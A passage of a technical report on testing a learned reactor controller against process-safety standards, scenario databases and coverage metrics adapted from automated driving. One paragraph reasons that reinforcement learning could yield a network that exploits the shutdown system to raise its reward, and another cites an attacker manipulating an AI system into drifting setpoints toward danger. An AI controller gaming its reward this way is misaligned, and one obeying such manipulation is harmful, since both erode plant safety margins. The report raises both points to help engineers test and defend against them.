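The figure of 0.1 upsets a year is close to the lowest rate that process-safety practice allows anyone to assume. Under HSE's guidance, the claimed rate for an ordinary control system may not be lower than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, which is 0.088 a year, or one in about 11 years. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 sets the same limit for control systems that do not conform to the standard. The 2016 edition keeps it, as Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis explains in a podcast in which he reads out the wording. IEC still sells that edition, with a 2017 amendment, as part of its set of standards (IEC, 2026).

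Marszal says the clause draws more complaints than any other in the standard. Most companies round its figure to 0.1 a year, which would mean ten dangerous failures a year in a plant with 100 control loops. He agrees that this is pessimistic but defends the number partly because staff can often alter an ordinary control loop without the formal review that a change to a safety system needs, so human mistakes add to hardware faults. Retraining a network would be such a change, and much harder to check than a new tuning constant.

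Unless the controller is designed, tested and maintained as a safety system, the calculation will use a failure rate of about once in ten years, even if the developer has proved that the controller fails only once in 1,000 years. A company can claim a lower rate if it meets those conditions, but for a learned controller this would raise the separate problem of standards for AI in safety functions.

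The developer also cannot assume a failure rate of 0.1 a year, because HSE expects operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis or industry data to support the claimed rate. Such data mostly describe valves, transmitters and computers that break, and do not cover a network that responds wrongly to a concentrated feed while every component works. In guidance that mostly cites documents from the 1980s and 1990s, HSE calls the use of a learning system for direct process control "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks. If tests suggest one dangerous upset a year, the developer has to use that rate in the calculation.

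Hazard reviews usually cover the failure of a single loop, in which one valve moves the wrong way. A network that replaces many loops and controls twenty valves could move several of them the wrong way at once. This would correctly count as one controller failure, but the protective layers might never have been sized for it.

### What the tests should count

The outcome that matters in a vehicle test is usually a collision or a near miss. Tests of a learned controller in a plant with working protective layers should instead measure how often the controller would trigger those layers and what state the plant would be in when they took over. Upsets that occur once in ten years are far easier to find and count than bursts, which would hardly ever appear in a simulation that included all the layers.

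Plant owners can also compare the result with an assumed demand rate, a figure the UN rules do not give carmakers. IEC requires the specification of a shutdown system to state the assumed sources of demand and how often they will arise, and requires the owner to check the real rate during operation. HSE adds that failures of the control system should not place more demands on the protective system than its designers anticipated. If the designers assumed 0.1 demands a year from the reactor's cooling control, that rate is the acceptance limit for demands caused by the network.

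The count alone is not enough, because the layers cope better with some upsets than with others. Splitting the upsets into kinds gives

$$f = \sum_k d_k \, p_k \, r_k$$

where $d_k$ is the yearly number of upsets of kind $k$, and $p_k$ and $r_k$ are the probabilities that the shutdown system and then the relief device fail to contain that kind. A learned controller could halve the total number of upsets and still make the plant more dangerous by adding a few of a bad kind.

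$p_k$ can be high even when the shutdown system works as built, for instance if the temperature rises too fast. Suppose the system needs 30 seconds after the tank passes 95 °C to stop the feed and bring cooling to full effect, and nothing can stop the reaction above 110 °C. In an ordinary upset under the old PID loops, the tank warms by 6 degrees a minute, so it gains 3 degrees in those 30 seconds and peaks near 98 °C. If the network has let unreacted material build up and the tank is warming by 40 degrees a minute, it gains 20 degrees and reaches 115 °C. A log would record each case as one high-temperature trip.

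Engineers should therefore run the same simulated scenarios with the old loops and with the network, and compare the state of the plant each time the temperature reaches the trip limit. They should record the rate of warming, the amount of unreacted material, the position of the cooling valve and any utility or sensor already out of service. They should look most closely at upsets that the old loops never produced, because nobody designed the protection layers for them.

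How engineers train the network can also affect the count. If every simulated trip works perfectly and restarts the exercise with only a small penalty, reinforcement learning may produce a network that runs close to the limit because doing so increases the total reward. The network would then be using the shutdown system as part of its normal control. This is an inference from how such training works, not a documented plant failure, but engineers can easily check it by measuring how close to 95 °C the network runs when only production is at stake.

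### When a trip is the wrong response

A trip can prevent a burst, but it also stops production, and the plant then has to start again. The network's ODD excludes start-up, so operators or the old loops have to handle it while temperatures and flows are changing. Operators may also have to bypass part of the shutdown system temporarily, because some of its limits make sense only in normal running.

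Suppose the network causes one trip a year, one restart in 100 leads to a dangerous upset, and the shutdown system is bypassed during the restart. Only the relief device is left to prevent a burst, and it fails one time in 100, so the restarts add $1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ bursts a year. That is as much as the upsets themselves contribute in the second row of the table. IEC requires the designers of a shutdown system to specify a maximum rate of false trips and any special procedures for restarting.

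This is a strong argument against tripping the reactor whenever it leaves its ODD. The right fallback depends on which condition of the ODD is no longer met. Returning control to the old PID loops is a milder response, and it works if the problem is in the network, for instance because the feed is outside the conditions the network was trained on. It does not work if the cooling has reached its limit, as when a coated wall and a rich, fast feed require a jacket colder than the cooling water. In that case, cutting the feed from 12 to 8 m³/h would reduce the heat from 660 to 440 kW, so the jacket could run at 36 °C.

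Such a switch would normally sit in the ordinary control system, so IEC would let the plant credit it with reducing the risk by less than a factor of ten. Simple protective functions like this often had no formal rules for testing or bypassing. Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03* reports that an American standard published in late 2025 now covers those that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less. Angela Summers, a co-chair of the committee that wrote the standard, told the magazine she had worked on cases where staff had bypassed or poorly managed an interlock outside the shutdown system, and the interlock failed.

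Some dangerous changes never trigger a trip. Koelemij describes an AI system, manipulated by an attacker, that moves setpoints in small steps, each plausible alone, until little margin is left. An optimiser that nobody has tampered with could do the same if its objective were badly chosen. The shutdown system monitors only a few variables, so it does not respond to harm that does not show up in any of them. In a waterworks, for example, a dosing controller could add too little disinfectant while every pressure and level stayed normal.

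Shutting down a water works is also not always safe, because the town goes on using water after treatment stops. Storage tanks may cover some hours, but if the pressure in the mains then falls, polluted groundwater can enter through leaks. Stopping a boiler that supplies steam to a hospital or to other process units also creates upsets elsewhere. Even within one site, states that are safe individually can be hazardous together, such as several units releasing gas to the same flare, and IEC asks designers to look for such combinations. *When Stopping Fails* similarly criticizes vehicles that stop and rely on everyone else to adapt.

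For such plants, the fallback has to be a reduced mode of operation. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, describes five levels of plant autonomy and puts this ability at the highest. When an important instrument fails, the plant switches to backup sensors or another control mode and keeps running until a planned shutdown. All three work or have worked for operating companies, and they present this as a goal for industry. A learned controller for a water works would have to pass tests in the reduced mode too, so the owner would get only part of the advantage that the reactor gets from a separate shutdown system.

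### When people are one of the layers

The burst calculation leaves out the operators, although they often act before the shutdown system does. HSE gives a typical failure rate of one in ten for an operator who has to take the right action on demand. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the rate may be one in 100. Including an operator with the typical failure rate would cut the original burst frequency from 0.00001 to 0.000001 a year, provided that the operator has a separate source of information and enough time to act.

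A learned controller can weaken both conditions. An alarm on tank temperature comes late if the controller has been compensating for deposits on the jacket wall. Borghesan and colleagues observe that automation already leaves operators passively supervising for long periods. But they also report that most plant upsets stem from human error, often because of how the organisation or the system works. More capable automation could therefore reduce the number of upsets while making people worse at handling the rest.

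Borghesan and colleagues expect remote operation to cope well with a slow connection, because control-room decisions rarely have to be made within seconds. A lost connection is worse, because the automation then has to take over from people, the reverse of the usual handover in a vehicle. The automation would have to handle the abnormal events that operators normally deal with, unless a safety system on site shut the plant down or paused it.

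A developer who relies on remote operators to respond when the reactor leaves its ODD should therefore make a working connection to them one of the ODD's conditions. While the connection is down, the operator's probability of failure is 1 instead of 0.1, so the estimated burst frequency is ten times higher. The tests should include upsets that begin during an outage, especially when both have the same cause, such as a storm that cuts the data link and the power to the coolant pumps.

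## What would a scenario database for process plants contain?

To test the reactor controller against upsets, an engineer first needs a list of them, with some idea of how often each happens and how it unfolds. The car industry gets such lists from databases of recorded traffic. Process plants seem to have no shared equivalent, although most have recorded their own sensor data for decades.

### How a driving database is built

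StreetWise, run by the Dutch research organisation TNO, is one of the better documented scenario databases. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) describes its method, which starts with vehicles that record the road as a list of objects, each with a type, position, speed and heading over time. TNO prefers these lists to raw camera and radar signals because they take up about a hundredth of the space and don't depend on the make of sensor.

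Software then cuts each object's record into activities, such as braking or changing lane, and tags them. A scenario category is a combination of tags. To find cut-ins, the software looks for moments when the recording car keeps its lane and a neighbouring car moves into that lane directly ahead. For each match it stores a few parameters, such as the speeds of the two cars, instead of the full recording. With enough matches, TNO can fit a probability distribution to the parameters and calculate the exposure, the expected number of such events per hour of driving. TNO can then draw values from the distribution to create new tests, including combinations of values that nobody has recorded. It also offers to run clients' own driving data through these steps.

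The scenario totals that databases advertise can be misleading. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten StreetWise categories. The data came from highD, a set of drone recordings of six German motorway sites with over 100,000 vehicles and 40,000 km of driving, rather than from StreetWise's own vehicles. They treated each vehicle in turn as the one under test, so a single overtaking manoeuvre can count twice, once from each car. Over 40% of the scenarios are one car following another at a steady speed, and only 2,992 are cut-ins.

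Dangerous events are even rarer. *SevDiff* (Laughter, 2026) found that at a motorway-style junction in Nanjing, only 3.5% of recorded interactions would have led to a collision within 1.5 seconds if the vehicles had kept their current speeds. The paper trained a generative model to produce more of these interactions at a requested severity, and at the most dangerous settings every sample was within half a second of the target. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the model describes each interaction by twelve summary figures, one of which is the severity.

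There are several other databases, and the industry has only recently begun to connect them. The University of Warwick's *Facilities and Equipment* page lists more than 270,000 scenarios and over 150 organisations for its Safety Pool, which the university expects UK regulators to use when they approve automated vehicles. Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein (2024), in *scenario.center*, reviewed Germany's PEGASUS project, Japan's SAKURA and France's ADScene, which had all concentrated on motorways. They built a database that also handles urban junctions and has a public demonstration. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on the European Commission's research site, the existing databases were developed in isolation and without common standards. SUNRISE, an EU project that finished in August 2025, designed a way to search many of them at once, according to CORDIS. Its successor,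 SYNERGIES, is meant to draw on Safety Pool, ADScene and StreetWise, among others. According to Connected Automated Driving's *SYNERGIES Platform Goes Live* (2026), SYNERGIES launched its platform in July 2026 and plans a second public release.

### A cut-in in three forms

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed the functional, logical and concrete levels because safety experts need descriptions they can discuss and simulators need numbers. A functional description of a cut-in might be "a car keeps its lane on a motorway, and a slower car from the next lane moves in front of it."

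With parameters $\psi_i$, ranges from $a_i$ to $b_i$ and chosen values $x_i$, *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) writes the logical and concrete forms as

$$LS = \{(\psi_i, [a_i, b_i])\}, \qquad CS = \{(\psi_i, x_i) \mid x_i \in [a_i, b_i]\}$$

The parameters below follow a study of cut-ins in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024). The speed ranges are illustrative.

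| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tested car | 80 to 130 km/h | 120 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 60 to 120 km/h, and below 95% of the tested car's speed | 90 km/h |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.5 to 1.5 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Time headway when the lane change starts | 0.2 to 2 s | 1 s |

Time headway is the gap divided by the tested car's speed, so a headway of one second at 120 km/h is a gap of about 33 metres. The tested car closes that gap at 30 km/h and would hit the other car after four seconds if neither braked. The other car needs 3.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide. Menzel and colleagues point out that someone still has to add what the tested car is expected to do before this becomes a test case.

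The parameters chosen to describe a scenario can change the test result. De Gelder and Op den Camp took the 2,992 cut-ins from highD and kept the 362 in which the other car was clearly slower and less than two seconds ahead. The real drivers had left enough room, so they replaced each recorded headway with ten values from 2 seconds down to 0.2. They ran four models of a careful driver through every case, once with the other car's recorded movements and once with a simplified version. When the simplified version had the car switch lanes instantly, the driver models had less time to react and often failed tests they had passed with the recorded movements. Adding the other car's acceleration as a parameter brought the results closer to those from the recordings. The best choice of parameters also depended on the driver model and on what counted as a failure.

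Some developers avoid part of this problem by converting recordings directly into concrete scenarios. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), for example, turns events from highD into runnable files with the real dimensions of each vehicle. Such files reproduce the recorded events more faithfully, but they don't provide the probabilities that a distribution would.

### Loss of cooling in the same three forms

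For the example reactor, the functional scenario could be that the coolant supply fails while the tank is running steadily at its setpoint, then returns some time later. The logical and concrete versions below use invented values that fit the ODD proposed earlier.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant flow that remains | 0 to 70% of the flow before the failure | 0% |
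| Time the flow takes to fall | 1 to 60 s | 10 s |
| Time until the supply returns | 1 to 60 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Feed flow | 8 to 12 m³/h | 10 m³/h |
| Feed concentration | 1.8 to 2.2 mol/L | 2.0 mol/L |
| Cooling-water temperature | 10 to 24 °C, but at most 20 °C when feed flow exceeds 11 m³/h | 18 °C |
| Heat transfer through the jacket wall | 80 to 100% of the clean value | 90% |
| Catalyst age | 20 to 300 days | 100 days |

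The logical scenario also needs a condition that limits the parameters to combinations in which the jacket can hold the tank at 80 °C before the failure starts. Without this condition, a random draw could combine a coated wall with a fast, rich feed, and the tank would already be overheating when the test began. Menzel and colleagues allow such conditions and require a scenario to be free of contradictions.

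Engineers can check the concrete case by hand before simulating it. Suppose the tank's contents need 10,000 kJ to warm by one degree. At this feed rate the jacket normally removes 500 kW, so without coolant the tank warms by about 3 degrees a minute and reaches 89 °C by the time the coolant supply returns. The true temperature is probably somewhat higher because the reaction speeds up as the tank warms, but the estimate is 6 degrees below the shutdown limit of 95 °C.

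During those three minutes, the network responds to the rising tank temperature by opening the coolant valve fully, but no coolant arrives. The scenario mainly tests how the network responds when the pump restarts and cold water rushes into the jacket through the open valve. If the network is slow to close the valve, the tank gets too cold and unreacted material builds up. The expected behaviour therefore needs a lower temperature limit as well as an upper one. For example, the tank should stay between 75 and 95 °C and return to between 78 and 82 °C within half an hour.

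If the coolant stays off for much longer than five minutes, the tank will reach the shutdown limit whatever the network does. These cases test the shutdown system and the relief device, and mixing them with the others would make any controller look bad. The UN's 2021 regulation on automated lane keeping uses a simulated skilled and attentive driver to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. In the plant, the old PID loops could serve as the benchmark for which shutdowns were preventable.

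A filter that clogs over three weeks also fits the functional scenario's description. It should have its own logical scenario, because a single range from one second to three weeks would waste most of the samples.

The ranges in the table are guesses, and a database ought to replace them with evidence. De Gelder and colleagues give a rule for this in the StreetWise report. Let $E$ be how often a kind of event happens, $p$ the probability that its parameters fall inside the chosen range, and $\varepsilon$ the rate of events that developers are willing to leave outside the range as not reasonably foreseeable. The range should satisfy

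$$E\,(1 - p) = \varepsilon$$

If the reactor loses its coolant once in five years and its owner will leave out only events rarer than once in 1,000 years, then $1 - p = 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005$, so the range has to include all but the most extreme one in 200 failures. But 20 years of records would contain about four failures, which are too few for any statistical method to reliably estimate that cutoff.

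### What could fill a plant database

Most of the possible sources of scenarios belong to the plant. Its historian is a database of sensor readings, its alarm log lists each limit crossed and each operator response, and its hazard studies describe what could go wrong.

Public collections of accident reports exist outside the plant. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates serious chemical accidents and publishes long reports on some of them. eMARS, run by the European Commission, holds the major-accident reports that EU countries must submit under the Seveso Directive, the EU law on major chemical hazards. ARIA, run by the French environment ministry, has tens of thousands of entries and also includes smaller incidents.

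The Tennessee Eastman benchmark, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993, is a simulated chemical plant with 20 built-in disturbances. Researchers have used it since then to compare controllers and fault detectors.

| Source | How often events happen | How they unfold over time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historian records | Yes, for one plant | Yes | Few serious upsets, mostly unlabelled |
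| Alarm logs | Yes, after cleaning | Only the order and times of alarms | Counts depend on the alarm settings |
| Hazard studies | Rough estimates at best | No, only narratives | Usually consider one failure at a time |
| Chemical Safety Board | No | Sometimes, within a narrative | Few accidents, all severe |
| eMARS | No | No, only narratives | Major accidents only |
| ARIA | Counts, but no operating hours | No, mostly short narratives | Uneven reporting |
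| Tennessee Eastman | No | Yes, simulated | One plant, with faults its designers chose |

The historian is the only source in the table with both real frequencies and real time courses, and the StreetWise method would work fairly well on it. Software could tag each variable as rising, steady or falling and search for combinations of these tags. However, the search rules would have to distinguish disturbances from the controller's own actions. For example, coolant flow also falls when the controller closes the valve because the feed is lean, so a rule for loss of cooling should match only when the flow falls while the valve stays where it is or opens.

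Engineers also can't simply replay the records against a new controller. Schuldes and colleagues describe the same problem with recorded traffic. If the tested car brakes where the recorded car did not, the car behind follows its old path and runs into it. They solve this by letting a driver model take over the other cars when a conflict arises. In the reactor, engineers could replay the feed and the cooling-water temperature as recorded, since the controller affects neither. A simulator would have to compute the tank and jacket temperatures, because those depend on what the new controller does.

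Alarm logs make it easier to find events in the historian, but they are a poor way to count them. A single upset can set off dozens of alarms, and a reading that hovers around its limit can trigger the same alarm hundreds of times.

Hazard studies supply almost ready-made functional scenarios, such as a HAZOP entry for "no flow" in the coolant line. TNO grades scenario categories on a five-level scale, from an initial idea to a stable definition with accurate statistics. A typical HAZOP entry would be at level one or two. HAZOP teams will usually have assumed a conventional controller, so their studies won't include anything specific to a neural network.

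The accident collections are a badly skewed sample of dangerous scenarios. In the earlier calculation, only one dangerous upset in 10,000 ended in a burst vessel. Most of the other 9,999 would never reach a public database, but they are needed to measure how often a controller's protection has to act. The collections also don't record how many reactors ran for years without trouble, so nobody can turn their counts into rates.

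Accident reports are better at explaining how layers of protection fail together. In 2007 a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida exploded and killed four people. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the cooling system had failed and had no backup, and that the relief device was inadequate for the runaway reaction. An engineer could write a good functional scenario from that report. But T2 ran a different reaction in batches, so the temperatures and times would be of little use for the example tank.

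The Tennessee Eastman disturbances are probably the closest thing process control has to a shared scenario catalogue. They include a sudden change in the reactor's cooling-water temperature, a sticking coolant valve and a slow drift in the reaction rate. In the original program, however, each disturbance can only be switched on or off, so it is closer to a concrete scenario than a logical one. Giving each one a range of sizes and start times would be easy and worth doing, but the catalogue would still lack data on how often each disturbance occurs, such as how often a coolant valve sticks. Separately, some upsets will be missing from all of these sources.

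### Plants do not share a road

In a proposition for debate accompanying the doctoral thesis *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, De Gelder (2022) holds that no single party can collect the driving data that scenario-based assessment needs, so several companies have to do it together. This is a judgement more than a measured result. The StreetWise report supports it by arguing that drivers still meet new kinds of scenario after millions of kilometres, so one organisation could not build a sufficiently complete collection for an ODD that spans several EU countries. TNO has an interest in this conclusion because it hosts a database that depends on sharing, but the argument is strong.

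The report makes an exception for a very restricted operational design domain (ODD), and one reactor on one site is about as restricted as an ODD can be. A plant owner therefore needs far fewer categories than a carmaker, but has to wait much longer for each event to occur. TNO illustrates its risk estimates with 20 to 60 hours of driving data for common situations such as cut-ins, whereas the reactor owner waits five years for one coolant failure. So de Gelder's conclusion probably holds for plants too, but mainly because the events are rare, not because they are varied.

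Sharing scenarios would be less useful for plants than it is for vehicles. Vehicles of one model drive on the same roads, and a car that cuts in 30 km/h slower is much the same problem for all of them. A three-minute loss of coolant warms the example tank by 9 degrees, but it would warm a tank with twice the contents and the same heat load by 4.5 degrees. In many waterworks it would not matter at all. Even two plants with identical tanks may differ in catalyst, valve size or control tuning.

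Scaling can remove some of these differences. For cars, time headway makes gaps at different speeds comparable. In the same way, a plant could divide the length of a coolant failure by the time its tank takes to reach the shutdown limit. In the example reactor, which takes five minutes to reach the limit, a three-minute failure would be 0.6, and another plant could test its own controller at 0.6. But this only makes severities comparable. It can't convert one site's distribution of failure lengths into another's, because those lengths depend on the site's spare pumps and power supply.

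Privacy is also a harder problem for plants. TNO can share scenarios without confidential data because they describe other people's cars on public roads and leave out the recording vehicle's equipment. A plant scenario has to describe the owner's equipment and chemistry. A record of one coolant failure could show a competitor how much heat the reaction releases, how fast the plant runs and how often its pumps break down. There are exceptions. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras, for example, has published sensor records of rare faults in its wells. Even carmakers share data cautiously. In SYNERGIES, a research partner was to convert 100 hours of a carmaker's driving data, and the carmaker gave it access only after the two had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

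### Sharing the categories and keeping the numbers

Under a more modest plan, plants would share scenario categories, the rules for detecting them, and equipment failure rates, while each owner keeps its parameter ranges and simulator. Much of this already exists. HAZOP teams use the same short list of deviations, and oil and gas companies have pooled equipment failure data through the OREDA project since the 1980s.

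Shared rates would help most for events that a plant has never experienced. Suppose reactors of this kind average 0.2 coolant failures a year in industry records, and the owner has seen none in ten years. If the engineers give the industry figure the same weight as ten years of the plant's own records, they have two failures in 20 years, or 0.1 a year. If they give it the weight of 100 years, they have 20 failures in 110 years, or about 0.18 a year. The estimate still depends on how similar they believe the other plants to be. The StreetWise report warns that simply merging traffic data from different sources gives inaccurate distributions, and the same may be true of plant data.

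Shared failure rates would also leave out the conditions most likely to expose a functional insufficiency, such as a concentrated feed or deposits on the jacket wall. The frequencies of these conditions would still have to come from the owner's records. *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data* (2022) notes that developers need realistic parameter distributions to estimate a scenario's probability. With only shared categories and failure rates, a plant would have a good list of things to test but no sound way to assign probabilities to much of it.

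A scenario database would be easier to build for standard equipment. A company that sells the same packaged boiler to hundreds of sites is in nearly the same position as a carmaker, because the burners, valves and controls are alike, the process involves only combustion and steam, and the company may already monitor many of the units remotely. It could build a database with real distributions for events such as a sudden drop in steam demand or a failing feedwater pump. The owner of a one-off reactor would have to rely on the reactor's own data historian, its hazard study and a simulator.

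## What could test coverage mean for a continuous process?

Once engineers have a list of upsets, they still have to decide how many to test and in how many variations. Carmakers base part of that decision on coverage, but it is difficult to choose the set of conditions, events or combinations to measure coverage against. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a review for the SUNRISE project, sorts existing measures by two properties that researchers at the University of York proposed in 2015. The result should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven and the number of failures found both lack these properties, because distance has no upper limit and nobody knows the total number of failures.

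### The measures used for driving

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, who extracted the 200,000 motorway scenarios mentioned earlier, ask whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD and, separately, whether the scenario categories cover everything relevant in the recordings, so that no important event goes unlabelled.

Their measure for the ODD uses tags, which are labels such as "truck" or "vehicle ahead in the left lane". Suppose there are $I$ tags and $J$ scenario categories, and let $N_{ij}$ be the number of scenarios in category $j$ with tag $i$. If engineers want at least $n$ examples of each pairing, tag-based coverage is

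$$\text{Cov}_{\text{tag}}(n) = \frac{1}{IJ} \sum_{i=1}^{I} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \min\Bigl(\frac{N_{ij}}{n},\, 1\Bigr)$$

The minimum stops a surplus in one pairing from making up for a shortage in another. The 18 tags and ten categories form 180 pairings, and coverage was 1.00 at $n = 10$. The published counts give about 0.97 at $n = 100$ and 0.88 at $n = 1{,}000$. Coverage falls because some manoeuvres are rare. For instance, the data contain only 819 merges into an occupied lane, so no tag can reach 1,000 in that category.

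Three other measures address the second question. Time-based coverage counts the moments in the recordings that belong to a scenario. With $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of all moments and $M(t)$ for the number of scenarios under way at time $t$,

$$\text{Cov}_{T}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \min\bigl(n, M(t)\bigr)$$

This came to about 75% for $n = 1$. For the rest of the time, no nearby vehicle fitted any of the ten categories. Adding a category for "no vehicle ahead" would have raised the figure to 100%, so a vague category can easily inflate it.

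Actor-based coverage asks which road users appear in a scenario. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of relevant road users and $\mathcal{B}$ the set that plays a main part in at least one scenario, it is

$$\text{Cov}_{A} = \frac{|\mathcal{A} \cap \mathcal{B}|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Vehicles counted as relevant if they were inside an imaginary box around the tested car. Coverage reached 100% only when the box was limited to the same lane and at most 10 metres ahead, and it dropped sharply when the box included neighbouring lanes.

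A vehicle can count as covered even if its scenario took place long before or after it was close. Actor-over-time coverage corrects for this. Suppose road user $a$ is relevant at $r_a$ moments and is part of a scenario at $s_a$ of them. With $m$ relevant road users in all, the measure is the average share:

$$\text{Cov}_{AT} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{a=1}^{m} \frac{s_a}{r_a}$$

The results were generally a little lower than for actor-based coverage. It is hard to do well on both questions at once. Adding rare categories helps label everything in the recordings, but each one also creates pairings with few examples, which lowers tag-based coverage.

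### What they become in a reactor

Tag-based coverage is the easiest kind to transfer to a continuous process. The categories become kinds of upset, and the tags become conditions from the ODD. Suppose ten years of records from the example reactor contain the following invented counts.

| Upset | Warm cooling water | Fast feed | Coated wall | Old catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change in feed flow | 40 | 120 | 25 | 60 |
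| Rich feed | 12 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Loss of cooling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Coverage is 0.83 at $n = 1$, 0.64 at $n = 10$ and 0.22 at $n = 100$, a much steeper fall than on the motorway. Engineers could raise coverage to 1 by simulating each of the three upsets 100 times under each condition. They would then have tested every pairing on the list but would know no more about how often each one happens.

The column for the coated wall also assumes that someone knows the state of the wall. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp distinguish coverage from completeness, which means whether the data contain all the relevant details. They warn that coverage can be high while important information is missing. Plant records without any measure of wall deposits are incomplete in this sense, however many upsets they contain.

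For a learned controller, engineers should also count what was in the training data. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes this for software that plans a car's route, using a measure similar to tag-based coverage. A pairing that is common in the reactor's operation but absent from training would be an obvious place to start testing.

Time-based coverage needs to be adapted, because a plant is steady most of the time. Suppose a reactor is steady for 8,500 of the 8,760 hours in a year and disturbed for 260, and the upset categories account for 195 of the disturbed hours. Coverage is 99% if "steady operation" counts as a category, but 75% if engineers leave the steady hours out, with 65 unexplained hours to investigate. Even then they would miss the slow growth of deposits, since the reactor looks steady while the controller compensates.

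Actors have no exact counterpart in a continuous process, but one option is to treat equipment items as actors. If eight items can affect the tank temperature and the scenarios involve all of them except the stirrer, coverage is seven eighths, and the engineers know to write a scenario with the stirrer next. But they can't decide which items are relevant by drawing a box around the reactor. They would have to trace pipes, cables and signals, because a transformer 300 metres away may power the coolant pump while the tank next door may have no connection to the reactor.

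Actor-over-time coverage doesn't work for equipment because a pump, unlike a passing car, is relevant all year. The measure would only give the share of the year that the pump spends in upsets, which ought to be low.

The other option is to treat disturbances as actors. Disturbances begin and end, and the measure could then reveal scenarios that stop too early. Suppose the coolant fails for three minutes and the tank needs another 27 to settle. Software that ends the scenario when the pump restarts would capture 10% of the disturbance and miss the rush of cold water afterwards, which is the hard part for the controller. However, a disturbance can enter $\mathcal{A}$ only after someone has recognised it. A drone above a motorway films every vehicle, so researchers can count those that fit none of their categories, but they can't count unnoticed disturbances that way.

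### Comparing tests with real operation

A condition can appear in the tests but be much more or less common there than in real operation. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) look for such differences by turning traffic scenes into graphs. Each road user is a node, and each link is a relation such as "follows" or "drives alongside". Software then searches the graphs for 18 common patterns, which accounted for 62% of the nodes.

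One comparison used 17,000 recorded scenes from American cities and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. A vehicle at an intersection moved out of its lane and revealed another vehicle ahead in 8.2% of the recorded scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. The gap in percentage points was wider for some pairs of patterns. Following and overtaking, for example, occurred together in 15.2% of recorded scenes and 1.8% of simulated ones.

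A plant's piping diagram is already a graph, but it hardly changes from year to year, so searching it for patterns would give the same result every minute. Engineers would have to add changing states to it, such as "feed fast" or "water warm", and count how often they occur together. If customers buy more of the product in summer, warm water and fast feed may coincide in 10% of recorded hours. A simulator that draws the two independently might combine them in only 1%. Comparing recorded and simulated frequencies in this way seems well worth doing, although Mühlenstädt and Bause mostly use graphs of single moments, which leave out how much time passes between events.

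The overall match between tests and operation also has a measure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, use the total variation distance,

$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} |\pi_k - \theta_k|$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of tests in category $k$ and $\theta_k$ is the share of real operation. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two have nothing in common. Because the true $\theta_k$ are unknown, the researchers combine observations with a prior, meaning what engineers believed beforehand, and let the weight of that prior vary. The result is a range instead of a single figure.

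In their example, 1,600 driving scenarios deliberately contain too much bad weather, night driving and heavy traffic, yet $D$ is below 0.005. This result is less reassuring than it looks because the distance grows almost exactly in proportion to the weight of the prior, as it would if the observations of "real operation" were the test counts themselves. The researchers list this kind of overlap between tests and reference data as a problem for future work.

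They also assume that observations are independent, which would be a serious error in a plant. Suppose engineers expected the jacket wall to become heavily coated in 25% of cleaning cycles, gave that prior the weight of 5 to 20 observations, and then saw heavy coating in one of ten cycles. The estimate is then 15 to 20%, depending on the prior's weight. If they instead enter 8,760 hourly readings, 876 of them with a coated wall, the estimate is 10.0% whether the prior has the weight of 5 observations or 20. This precision is false because the readings within a cycle are nearly identical.

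A poor match can also be deliberate. If a reactor spends 70, 15, 10 and 5% of its time in four conditions and a test suite divides its effort equally among them, $D$ is 0.45. The equal split is a sensible way to look for failures in the rare conditions, and is misleading only if someone reports the suite's average failure rate as the reactor's.

### Counting combinations

Most of the measures so far cover conditions one or two at a time. To see what happens when conditions combine, suppose the reactor's test plan varies five attributes, using four feed flows, three feed concentrations, three cooling-water temperatures, two catalyst ages and six faults. The faults are a three-minute loss of coolant, a sticking coolant valve, a stuck temperature sensor, a surge in the feed, a feed meter that reads low, and a stopped stirrer.

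Six tests are enough to include every value once. Testing every full combination takes $4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 6 = 432$. A common compromise is to include every pair of values, such as "fast feed with a stopped stirrer". Multiplying the numbers of values for each of the ten pairs of attributes gives

$$12 + 12 + 8 + 24 + 9 + 6 + 18 + 6 + 18 + 12 = 125$$

pairs. Each test includes ten of them. At least 24 tests are necessary, because each of the four feed flows has to meet each of the six faults, and in this case 24 are also sufficient. Engineers call such a set a covering array.

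The case for testing pairs of factors comes from software. According to NIST, the US standards institute, one or two interacting factors cause most software failures, and several studies found that tests of all four- to six-way combinations detected every fault that exhaustive testing did. This may not hold for a reactor, where heat and chemistry may cause failures as well as code.

### Why timing dominates

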